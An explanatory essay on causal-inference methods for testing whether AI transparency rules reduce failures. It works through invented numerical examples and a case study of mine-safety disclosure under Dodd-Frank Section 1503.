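# How to tell whether transparency reduces AI failures

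## The causal question and its terms

Governments and companies increasingly try to make artificial intelligence safer by making it more transparent. A transparency intervention is a rule or practice that gives people information about a system or organisation that they did not have or could not easily use. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data. The European Union's AI Act contains a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authorities. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) cites figures showing that some 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as such a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Much other disclosure is voluntary, including the documents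 that twelve companies published or updated in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

Most transparency measures are meant to reduce failures. Suppose somebody ranks AI developers by how much they publish, counts the harmful incidents at each, and finds that the more open developers have fewer. That correlation alone would not show that openness made them safer, because it has at least three other possible explanations.

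### Rival explanations

Suppose one developer's managers worry a great deal about safety. They pay for a large testing team, hold back a model that fails its tests, and publish long reports on both. A competitor's managers do none of this. The first developer will disclose more and have fewer incidents, but it would have just as few if it hadn't published the reports. The managers' concern for safety is a confounder, a factor that influences both how transparent a developer is and how many failures occur.

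Causation can also run from safety to openness. A developer whose chatbot almost never gives dangerous advice loses little by publishing its error rate, while one whose chatbot often does has good reasons not to publish, some of them legal. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that full compliance with AB 2013 can expose a developer to lawsuits over copyright or privacy, so ignoring the law may be cheaper. If only developers with few failures publish, openness will correlate very closely with safety even though it has prevented no failures.

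Finally, an accident can lead to both disclosure and repairs. After an accident in October 2023, the self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles. A recall both discloses a defect and repairs it, so a chart of Cruise's history would show openness rising just as the defect went away. Allmendinger and colleagues list this case with two others, Meta's closure of face recognition on Facebook and Snap's new safeguards for its chatbot, and they credit the changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure. Chance adds to the problem, because a year bad enough to force a company to disclose will often be followed by a better one, whatever the company does.

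An older case shows how hard it is to rule this out. In 2000 the American public learned of a long series of crashes involving defective Firestone tyres and top-heavy sport utility vehicles, which killed 271 people. Congress responded with a law that required rollover ratings for each car model. In *Full Disclosure*, a comparative study of disclosure policies, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) report that thirty models earned only one or two stars in 2001 and that only one did by 2005. They conclude that the policy appeared to work, and it may have. But the crashes had also made rollovers national news, and they credit that attention, along with the ratings, with the faster spread of stability control. Regulators also changed the rollover test in 2004, between the two counts. The ratings did not have to appear on showroom stickers until September 2007, so it is less clear how many buyers had seen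 them.

### The chain from disclosure to fewer failures

If openness does reduce failures, it has to do so through somebody's actions. Four terms help to say whose.

- **Disclosure** is the release of information by the organisation it concerns or by a regulator, to the public or to a limited audience.
- **Verification** is a check, by someone other than the discloser, of whether the disclosed information is true.
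- A **governance response** is what regulators, customers, workers, investors or managers do because of the information, such as fining, boycotting, redesigning or pausing.
- A **failure** is an event in which a system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. A near miss is an event that could have become one.

Put in order, they form a chain:

disclosure → verification → governance response → fewer failures

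Disclosure depends on lawmakers requiring the right facts and organisations providing them, but lawmakers often require other facts. A person who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her data needs some way to query the training set, and Shen and colleagues find no current policy that mandates one. On this point, AB 2013 only requires developers to say whether the data include any personal information. SEC filings have a similar defect, since the law requires them to cover risks to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.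 The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Verification requires an auditor, regulator, competitor or outside researcher with enough access to check. Food labels, which many advocates of AI transparency take as their model, are a discouraging precedent. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data are harder to check than vitamin content because a trained model reveals little about the data used to train it.

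Next, somebody has to understand the information, care about it and have an alternative in order to respond. American employers must post data sheets about hazardous chemicals at work, and one study that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Even a worker who understands all of it may be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to use another chemical.

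The last link depends on the discloser, who must notice the response and change the thing that causes harm. Fung and colleagues say a policy has *effects* when people change their behaviour because of it, but is *effective* only when those changes advance its purpose. In their example, a nutrition label leads shoppers to choose cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which changes their behaviour without reducing heart disease. Similarly, an AI developer could tune a model to the one safety test whose results it must publish, while the model's behaviour elsewhere stays the same or gets worse.

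Managers may also skip part of the chain by acting on information before anyone outside has read it. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies, once they had to disclose their toxic pollution, began to cut it before the public and the press reacted. So evidence that nobody reads a disclosure is not enough to show that the disclosure has no effect.

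### Public disclosure and confidential reporting

The possible responses to information depend on who receives it. Public disclosure can reach buyers, journalists, investors and plaintiffs. Confidential reporting reaches a regulator, who can order a change, or peers, who can look for the same fault in their own systems. Confidential reports cannot cause a boycott, but an organisation that does not fear one may report more candidly, which is the usual argument for keeping near-miss reports confidential in fields such as aviation.

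AI policy contains both kinds. Under the EU's AI Act, serious-incident reports go to market surveillance authorities and not to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues consider this a weakness because they think publicity is what gives companies an incentive to reduce risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the right audience. It still leans towards the public, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a harm and that governments have limited resources. Both arguments concern incentives and detection, not what engineers learn from each other's mistakes. We therefore can't infer much about a confidential reporting scheme from evidence that public grades work or fail.

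### What "effect" means

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two outcomes for the same unit. If the unit is one developer in one year, Y(1) is the number of failures the developer would have with a given transparency intervention, and Y(0) is the number without it. These are the developer's potential outcomes, and the effect of the intervention on this developer is Y(1) − Y(0). If the developer would have 8 failures with the intervention and 11 without, the effect is −3, meaning the intervention prevents three failures.

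We can observe only one of the two numbers. If the developer was subject to the intervention that year, we see Y(1), and if it was not, we see Y(0). The number we don't see is the counterfactual. We can't get it from more data about the same developer, because next year's model will be different and have different users.

Researchers therefore usually try to estimate the average effect over many developers, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average. Subtracting the average number of failures at closed developers from the average at open ones can give the wrong answer, as the following invented numbers show. Developers A and B have safety-minded managers and publish, while C and D lack such managers and don't publish.

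| Developer | Publishes? | Y(1) | Y(0) | True effect | Failures we observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | yes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | no | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| D | no | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The open developers average 3 failures and the closed ones 10, a difference of −7. The true effect is zero for all four developers, so the whole gap would have existed even if none of them had published anything.

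If publishing would instead have cut C's failures from 9 to 5 and D's from 11 to 7, the average effect would be −2. That is a real benefit, and a law that forced C and D to publish would be worth having. Yet the last column would not change. The same observations fit both a useless intervention and a useful one, and distinguishing them requires further assumptions or a better design.

The notation also requires specifying the intervention. A voluntary blog post and an audited report with penalties for omissions are different treatments, and each has its own Y(1). Even the penalties vary widely. Shen and colleagues put the likely civil penalty for breaking AB 2013 at up to $2,500 per violation, compared with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the AI Act's transparency provisions. Transparency therefore has no single effect on AI failures, because the effect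 depends on the particular rule and the developers it applies to.

### Does mandated disclosure work?

Legal scholars and political scientists were arguing about disclosure laws long before AI developers had to comply with any. The sharpest critics, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider, collected several hundred disclosure statutes from three American states for *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and surveyed the empirical literature on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields. They concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose", and they also think it drives out better regulation. Four years later, in a summary of the pair's book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar went further and wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

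Ben-Shahar and Schneider's explanation is that success requires a long series of unlikely achievements by lawmakers, disclosers and readers. If a policy depends on four steps, and each succeeds 70% of the time independently of the others, the policy succeeds about 24% of the time. But this calculation assumes that every step is necessary, and the chemical companies that cleaned up early suggest that this isn't always so. The thesis is also limited to standardised information that a law forces on a person facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient or a borrower, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider say outright that information sometimes helps people decide. Much of their case concerns whether such people understand what they read and choose better. That is a different question from whether a company's products then fail less often, and a company may well respond to a regulator or an insurer who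 reads the reports for a living. *Defending Disclosure*, a review of the book in The Regulatory Review, argues more broadly that they overreach and pass over many cases in which mandates seem to work.

Fung and colleagues defend only targeted transparency, their term for mandates to publish standardised, comparable facts about specific products or practices for a defined public purpose. They argue that these mandates succeed when the facts are valuable to users, easy to understand, and available when users make decisions. But after comparing eighteen major policies, they call such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". The two camps therefore agree that many mandates fail, and disagree about whether better design can fix them.

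AI looks like a hard case even by the standards of transparency's defenders. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools when no agreed metrics exist, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when agencies lack the capacity to run the scheme. AI lacks agreed metrics, and Bommasani and colleagues note the absence of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, warns in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay on AI, that transparency can take years or decades to make products safer. Her main example, American financial reporting, began in the 1930s without standardised reports and did not initially cover railroads or banks. If she is right, a disappointing study one year after a law takes effect proves little. But the same reasoning could excuse a useless law for decades, so defenders should say in advance when they expect failures to have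 fallen.

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at the request of California's governor, take a middle position. They treat transparency as an "instrumental, rather than terminal, goal" that often needs independent verification before it can deliver accountability. Their main historical example is the tobacco companies, which confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research but disputed it in public. That record is good evidence that concealment can do damage and that a company's word is not enough. We cannot infer from it how many deaths an early disclosure rule would have prevented, since that depends on how smokers and regulators would have responded. Bommasani and colleagues are themselves cautious about the size of the benefit, and describe the effects of transparency as diffuse, indirect and often difficult to measure.

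## Conditions for reading a difference in failures as an effect

The observed failures of the four invented developers were not enough to tell a useless intervention from a useful one, so researchers have to add assumptions. Assumptions *identify* an effect if only one effect size fits the data under them. The textbook *Causal Inference* by Hernán and Robins (2024) sets out three conditions for non-experimental data, and it assumes a fourth almost throughout, that units do not affect one another. Hernán and Robins call their three conditions "often heroic". A study of failures needs a fifth condition, because researchers can count only the failures that somebody has noticed and recorded.

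Below, A = 1 for a developer subject to the intervention and A = 0 for one that is not, and a stands for either value. Y is still the number of failures.

### A well-defined intervention

The failures we observe at a developer with the intervention must be the intended Y(1), and those at a developer without it must be the intended Y(0). In notation, Y = Y(a) whenever A = a. Hernán and Robins call this condition consistency. It fails when one label covers several treatments, even though it looks like a tautology.

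In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and known weaknesses. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and an outside auditor can check it. Suppose audited safety cases prevent four failures a year per developer and system cards prevent none. A study that codes both as "transparent" will find an effect of −1 failures a year if a quarter of the transparent developers have safety cases and the rest have system cards, and −3 if three quarters have safety cases, so a legislator can't tell from either result which document to require.

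"The effect of transparency" has no single value, because a developer can raise its score on an openness index in different ways, such as publishing incident logs or writing longer blog posts. Hernán and Robins describe the same problem with body weight. In their example, Zeus gains 20 kg by the age of 40. If he does it by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49, and if he does it by eating more, he doesn't. Nobody can change a person's weight except by some other action, so the effect of the gain depends on which action it is. To ask a usable question about transparency, a researcher has to specify the document, who reads it, who checks it and what happens if it is false. Some details can be left out. Hernán and Robins note that a study of exercise can ignore whether people run clockwise round the park, though they admit that we can only rely on expert agreement to decide which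 details to ignore.

The effect of transparency can also depend on whether the developer chose it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding, where mothers assigned to start may continue for a different length of time than mothers who chose to start, and this may change the effect on the infant's weight. Similarly, a developer that volunteers a safety report may act on what it learns while writing it, whereas one that is legally required to publish may leave the writing to its lawyers. Even a perfect study of voluntary reports could therefore mislead us about the effect of a mandate.

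Finally, some developers in the data must have received the treatment. We can't estimate the effect of an audited safety case from years in which developers published only system cards, however carefully we define the term.

### Comparable groups

Developers with the intervention and developers without it must be alike in the failures they would have had under either condition. Statisticians call this exchangeability and write it Y(a) ⊥ A, where ⊥ means "is independent of". The earlier example of safety-minded managers violates this condition.

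Researchers often assume a weaker condition, Y(a) ⊥ A | L, which requires the groups to be alike only among units that share the measured characteristics L. Suppose a regulator audits 50 of 100 AI systems and concentrates on those in hospitals, where failures are more common.

| Kind of system | Audited | Failures per audited system | Unaudited | Failures per unaudited system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
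| Hospital | 30 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Office | 20 | 2 | 40 | 3 |

The audited systems average 5.6 failures and the unaudited ones 4.8, so audits appear to do harm. But audited hospital systems have four fewer failures than unaudited hospital systems, and audited office systems have one fewer than unaudited ones. The regulator simply audited more of the dangerous kind. Standardisation corrects for this by giving each kind its weight in the whole population:

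average under treatment a = Σ E[Y | A = a, L = l] × Pr[L = l], summed over all kinds l

Hospital systems make up 40% of the population, so the average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 with audits and 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6 without them. The estimated effect is −2.2.

This calculation is right only if the regulator's choice *among* hospital systems had nothing to do with their risk. If she picked the ones with the worst reputations, audits prevent more failures than we calculated. Hernán and Robins give the example of doctors who prefer to transplant hearts into non-smokers. Patients with transplants would then live longer than equally ill patients without them, partly because they don't smoke, and a researcher with no data on smoking couldn't separate this from the effect of the transplant. Collecting data on more characteristics makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it, because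 testing it would require knowing which failures the audited systems would have had without an audit.

### Treated and untreated units of every relevant kind

If the regulator had audited all 40 hospital systems, there would be no unaudited hospital systems to compare them with. A researcher could assume that audits help hospital systems as much as office systems, but in the example that would understate the benefit by a factor of four. Positivity rules out this problem by requiring that every kind of system have some chance of being audited and some chance of not being audited, written Pr[A = a | L = l] > 0 for every kind l in the population and both values of a.

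Positivity has the advantage that researchers can often check it by counting. Studies of AI laws are likely to fail the check because lawmakers tend to aim these laws at the largest developers. If a law covers every developer of the most capable models, the developers left for comparison have weaker models and different customers. A researcher can still estimate the law's effect on the kinds of developer that appear in both groups, but these may not be the developers people are worried about.

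### No interference

Writing Y(1) also assumes that a developer's failures depend only on its own treatment. For n developers, this means Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ). Statisticians often combine this assumption with the requirement that each treatment have only one version, and call the two together the stable-unit-treatment-value assumption (SUTVA), a name Donald Rubin introduced in 1980.

Suppose two chatbot developers each have 10 failures, all caused by people who misuse the chatbots. The first developer comes under an audit rule and starts refusing suspicious requests, and some of the people it refuses move to the second developer's chatbot. The first developer now has 8 failures and the second has 12. The difference between them is −4, but the total is still 20.

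Interference can also hide a benefit. If the first developer publicly reports a fault and the second repairs the same fault in its own chatbot, both may fall to 7 failures. The difference between them is then zero, even though the rule has prevented six failures. A study that uses competitors as its comparison group could therefore miss much of a reporting scheme's benefit.

### The same measurement in both groups

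Researchers count recorded failures, and the detection probability is the chance that a failure which occurs also gets recorded. It must not depend on the intervention:

Pr[recorded | failure, A = 1] = Pr[recorded | failure, A = 0]

A transparency intervention often changes what people record. A developer that must report incidents may install monitoring software and find failures it used to overlook, so its count goes up even if the system is no more dangerous. A developer that expects bad publicity may instead start to classify failures as user errors, which lowers its count without making the system safer. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring failures with a source that the intervention doesn't affect, such as hospital admissions or insurance claims, when one exists.

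### Random assignment

The design a researcher can use depends largely on how units come to receive their treatments. Rubin argues in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) that a model of this assignment is more fundamental to causal inference than a model of the outcomes.

In a randomised experiment, chance makes the assignment. A regulator could draw lots to choose which 100 of 200 AI systems to audit, and the estimate is a simple subtraction:

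effect = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

If the audited systems average 6 failures and the others 9, the estimated effect is −3. The key assumption is that the lottery alone determined who got an audit. A lottery's outcome doesn't depend on managers' concern for safety or anything else that influences failures, so the groups are comparable on average, even in characteristics that nobody has measured. Positivity also holds, since every system could have landed in either group. In a small experiment, the groups can still differ by chance. If a regulator drew lots to choose two of the four invented developers, the two with safety-minded managers would end up in the same group one time in three.

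Randomisation does not guarantee the other conditions. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials of an operation with the same protocol and identical patients. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, hospitals assign surgeons without regard to risk, and many patients die. Two randomised trials of "an audit" could disagree for the same reason if one regulator sent its best auditors to the riskiest systems and the other did not.

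Researchers can sometimes measure interference instead of assuming it away. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes a design by Hudgens and Halloran for units that affect others only within their own group, such as a village. Researchers randomly decide what share of each group to treat, then randomly choose which units within the group to treat. Suppose a regulator did this with separate national markets for chatbots, and displaced users behaved as in the earlier example. Developers average 10 failures in markets without audits. In markets where the regulator audits half of them, the audited developers average 8 and the unaudited ones 12. The direct effect, as defined in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), is 8 − 12 = −4. The indirect effect on unaudited developers is 12 − 10 = +2, and the overall effect on the average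 developer is zero. The design works only if users stay in their own market. That assumption seems reasonable for hospital software in different regions, but less so for chatbots that anyone can reach online.

### Difference-in-differences

Legislators rarely draw lots. When a law covers some developers and not others, researchers can instead subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group:

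effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Each term is an average number of failures. Here is an invented example.

| Developers | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Not covered | 15 | 12 | −3 |

Failures fell by six among the covered developers and by three among the others, which were not subject to the law. If the covered developers' failures would also have fallen by three without the law, they would have had 17 failures instead of 14, so the law's effect is −3. This is an average for the covered developers only, and we can't infer from it how the law would affect the others.

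The key assumption is parallel trends: without the law, average failures in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write it as

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 0]

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after. The groups may start at different levels, as they do here, so lasting differences in how much managers care about safety do no harm. Differences that change over time do. If the covered developers also switched to a better base model in the year the law took effect, the design would credit the law with the improvement. The assumption also depends on the scale. Uncovered developers improved by three failures, which is 20%. A 20% improvement would have taken the covered developers to 16, and the effect would then be −2.

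A second assumption is that the law has no effect before it begins. AI developers can read a bill months before it becomes law. If the covered developers had already cut their failures from 22 to 20 in anticipation, their true counterfactual would be 22 − 3 = 19 and the law's effect would be −5. The design would leave out the early reduction of 2.

Researchers usually defend parallel trends by showing that the two groups moved together in earlier years. Roth and colleagues explain that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because such tests often have low statistical power and would probably miss a real divergence. Publishing only the studies that pass adds further distortion. They recommend checking how large a violation would change the conclusion. One approach assumes that the trends diverged by no more after the law than before it. If the largest earlier divergence was two failures,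 the effect in the example lies between −5 and −1, and the law still seems useful. If it was four, the effect lies between −7 and +1, and we can't say whether the law helped.

Standard methods for calculating the margin of error also assume many separate treated and untreated units, but a law on advanced AI may cover only a few developers. The calculation needs further care when developers come under a law at different times.

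### Regression discontinuity

Some laws apply only above a threshold. Suppose an audit law covers AI developers with annual revenue of at least $100 million. A developer earning $101 million is probably much like one earning $99 million, except that it has to have an audit. A regression discontinuity design compares developers on either side of such a cutoff. With X for revenue and c for the cutoff, the formula is

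effect at the cutoff = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the average number of failures as revenue approaches the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as revenue approaches it from below. If these are 7 and 9, the effect is −2. The key assumption is continuity, which means that average failures would not jump at $100 million if there were no law, or if every developer had an audit.

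*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), by Cattaneo and Titiunik, describes a study that used this design. In 1965 the US government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for money from Head Start, a social programme for children. Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality in counties that barely qualified for this help with mortality in counties that barely missed out. Cattaneo and Titiunik consider the design one of the most credible alternatives to an experiment because the rule that assigns the treatment is public and anyone can verify it. In other non-randomised designs, researchers often have to guess why some units received the treatment.

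The most important threat is that units can choose their side of the cutoff. A county could hardly change its 1960 poverty rate in 1965, but a developer just over the line could move a product into a separate company. The developers who do this may be the ones with the most to hide, which would make the two sides no longer comparable. An unusual cluster of developers just below $100 million would be a warning sign. Researchers also run placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, such as a jump in failures at $80 million. If they find one, something other than the law is probably affecting failures.

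The estimate applies only to developers near the revenue cutoff. An audit might prevent two failures at a developer with revenue of $100 million, but none or twenty at a developer with a hundred times that revenue. If other legal duties begin at the same cutoff, the estimate also includes their effects.

### Dividing a joint effect among its parts

Laws often combine disclosure with outside checks and penalties. Legislators who want to know which part reduces failures can't learn that from an estimate for the whole package, even a perfect one. Suppose these are the true failure rates per 100 deployments under each combination of disclosure and audits.

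| | No audits | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | 10 | 9 |
| **Disclosure** | 10 | 6 |

Disclosure alone achieves nothing, perhaps because nobody believes unaudited claims. Audits alone prevent one failure and the two together prevent four. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that remains after we subtract both separate effects:

interaction = (6 − 10) − (10 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −3

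A study that compares the package with no law at all measures only the 10 and the 6. It would find the same two numbers if disclosure alone cut the rate to 7 and audits alone cut it to 9, with no interaction between them. A legislator who wants to save the cost of audits therefore needs to know what disclosure does alone. Dropping audits would lose the entire benefit if disclosure has no effect without them, but only a quarter of it if disclosure alone cuts the rate to 7.

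Even all four numbers don't determine a unique share for each part. Disclosure contributes nothing if we add it first and −3 if we add it after audits. Both figures are correct, and any rule for splitting the interaction is a convention. Researchers could instead measure what happens when a government adds or removes one part while the others stay as they are, using an experiment that assigns every combination at random. With penalties as a third part, there are eight combinations, but some can't exist. For example, a regulator can't fine anyone for a false disclosure if nobody has disclosed anything.

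Mediation analysis tries to do with less. It takes a single treatment and asks how much of its effect passes through a particular consequence, called the mediator. Suppose a regulator publishes audit results for a random half of AI systems and then orders repairs at some of them. Let M(1) be the orders a developer would receive if its results were public and M(0) those it would receive if they were secret. The notation of Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, allows us to split the total effect of publication into two parts:

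- effect through orders = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))
- effect by other routes = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The term Y(1, M(0)) is the number of failures that would occur if the results were published but the regulator issued the orders it would have issued had they been secret. No study can observe this number, because once the results are published, the regulator acts on published results.

Imai and colleagues prove that researchers can nevertheless estimate both averages under an assumption called sequential ignorability. Its first part requires that publication is as good as random, which the lottery guarantees. Its second part requires that the orders are as good as random too, among developers with the same publication status and the same measured background X:

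Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X

Here a′ and a are any two treatment values, and m is any value of the mediator. Regulators would normally violate this condition because they order repairs where they expect the most failures. Orders would then be correlated with high failure counts even if every order helped, and the analysis would underestimate the effect of governance.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the second report attached more importance to public order and appeared less tolerant of the Klan. The experimenters wanted to show that the greater concern for public order caused the lower tolerance, but they had randomised the news reports and not the students'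 attitudes. A student's political ideology could have influenced both attitudes.

Published audit results may lead to press coverage, which puts pressure on both the regulator and the developer. Because publication causes this coverage, measuring and adjusting for it can't recover the two effects without a further assumption. Researchers can't test sequential ignorability even in a randomised experiment, so Imai and colleagues propose calculating how the answer would change if an unmeasured factor affected both the mediator and the outcome. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* stresses that the mediator must also be well defined, and "the regulator responded" could mean anything from a letter to a recall. To get a clearer answer, a regulator could draw lots again to decide which published findings to follow up, but this would measure the effect of follow-up by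 lottery, not of follow-up as regulators normally practise it.

### Carrying an effect to another industry

Most of the good evidence on transparency comes from industries other than AI. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers can transfer an effect measured in one population to another. They complain that researchers usually "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they try to write those assumptions down.

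Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age equally in both cities, we can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the age distribution of New York:

effect in the new population = Σ (effect for group l) × P*(l)

P*(l) is the share of group l in the new population. The calculation resembles standardisation, with somebody else's weights.

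Suppose a law makes lift-maintenance firms publish their breakdown rates. It prevents five failures per 100 contracts where customers can easily switch to another firm, and one per 100 where they can't. Eighty per cent of lift customers can easily switch, so the average effect is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−1) = −4.2 failures per 100 contracts. If only 20% of AI customers can easily switch, the corresponding figure for AI is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.8. This reweighting requires data on how easily customers can switch in both industries. The weights also need to describe the AI industry once the law is in force, because publication might lead customers to demand contracts they can leave.

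Suppose the researchers recorded whether each firm had many competitors, but not how easily its customers could switch. Among lift firms, having many competitors nearly always means that customers can switch, so the effect for that group is close to −5. Many AI developers have competitors too, so reweighting by competitors would predict an effect of almost −5 for them. But an AI customer may have built its software around one model and be unable to leave. The prediction is far too optimistic because the number of competitors doesn't indicate how easily AI customers can switch, as it does for lift customers.

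Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills, which in their example vary with age but don't themselves change how people respond to the treatment. The Los Angeles result needs adjustment if New Yorkers' language skills differ because they are older, but not if they differ because New Yorkers learn languages earlier. When nobody has measured age, the data fit both explanations, and collecting more data of the same kind can't show which is correct.

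Pearl and Bareinboim make such judgements explicit by drawing diagrams that mark every mechanism in which two populations might differ. Leaving a mechanism unmarked amounts to claiming that the populations share it. For lifts and AI, one such claim would be that suppliers under equal pressure from customers prevent equally many failures. That is doubtful, because a maintenance firm knows how to replace a worn cable, while an AI developer may know about a failure without knowing how to remove it. If the claim is false, −5 is the wrong figure even for AI customers who can switch, and no choice of weights will correct it.

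## Publishing safety violations at US mines and workplaces

Researchers have used two of these designs to study publicity about safety violations in the United States. In 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about penalties above a cutoff. In 2010 Congress required publicly traded companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, which left mines with other owners as a comparison group. In both cases, government inspectors had found the violations before anyone publicised them. The studies therefore test the effect of telling more people about verified violations, rather than the effect of a company describing itself, as AI developers do in system cards.

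### A record that was already public

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding a mine-safety provision, Section 1503, to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial markets. The section requires mine owners registered with the SEC to list serious citations from inspectors, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a notice within four business days when an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which stops work and clears miners from part of a mine.

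The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects mines, had published these facts on its website since 2000, typically within 24 hours of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and its records were hard to connect with a company that investors would recognise. For example, the site listed the Bridger Coal Company as the operator of the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming. An investor would have to work out that PacifiCorp owned two-thirds of that company, and that Berkshire Hathaway owned PacifiCorp.

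Most disclosure laws both reveal new facts and spread them, but Section 1503 only spread facts that were already on MSHA's website. The website would have existed without the law, so it is part of both Y(1) and Y(0), and new facts can't explain a difference between the two. That leaves the effect of wider dissemination, which still combines several changes. The reports add up the records of all of a company's mines, they reach investors and journalists who never look at MSHA's website, and top executives have to certify them every quarter.

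### Fewer citations, fewer injuries and less coal

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare mines with SEC-registered owners to other American mines before and after the law. The percentages below come from the 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, while the published article's abstract gives only the direction of each effect.

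The data run from 2002 to 2013. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the 2,726 mines of registered owners relative to some 23,500 others. Injuries also fell, by about 13%, with estimates from 12% to 16% depending on the statistical model. The fall in citations alone would not show that miners were safer, because it is debatable how much complying with mine regulations prevents accidents. The registered owners' mines averaged 1.45 serious injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. If the law caused the whole fall in injuries, it prevented roughly one serious injury a year for every 500 miners.

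As safety improved, output per hour worked fell by 7.1% at registered owners' coal mines relative to other coal mines. Labour makes up about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, so Christensen and colleagues put the cost at about 0.9% of revenue. (Their abstract calls the 0.9% a fall in productivity, as does Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where three of them worked.) The lost output is also evidence that the improvement was real, because a company that had merely become better at hiding injuries would have had no reason to dig less coal per hour.

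### Did the filings cause the fall?

Publicly traded companies own larger mines than other owners and a different mix of surface and underground mines. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups' citations, injuries and productivity had moved together before the law, and that matching mines by size and type made little difference to the results. Roth and colleagues warned that tests of earlier trends can easily miss a real divergence, but these tests cover most of a decade and thousands of mines. Most of the change came from improvement at the publicly traded companies' mines, so cuts in private owners' safety spending during the 2008 financial crisis probably don't explain most of it.

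The Upper Big Branch disaster is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it came just before the law and could have made mines safer by itself. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining* (2015), by Gowrisankaran and three co-authors, examined earlier disasters and found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by between 17% and 83%, and productivity fell by 11%. Christensen and colleagues attribute the same pattern to Section 1503, so the lost output doesn't show whether the disaster or the law was responsible. Their comparison removes any reaction to the disaster that was equal across the country, but not one that was stronger at registered companies or in states where those companies own many mines.

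Christensen and colleagues therefore ran a kind of placebo test. In January 2006, two accidents in West Virginia killed 14 workers, and Congress then passed the MINER Act, which applied to all mines regardless of owner. Newspaper articles and internet searches about mine safety rose sharply, as they did again in 2010. If public anger pushes registered owners harder than private ones, their mines should also have improved more after 2006, and they did not. This is reassuring, but it is one earlier episode with half as many deaths, and boards and investors may have viewed the two episodes differently.

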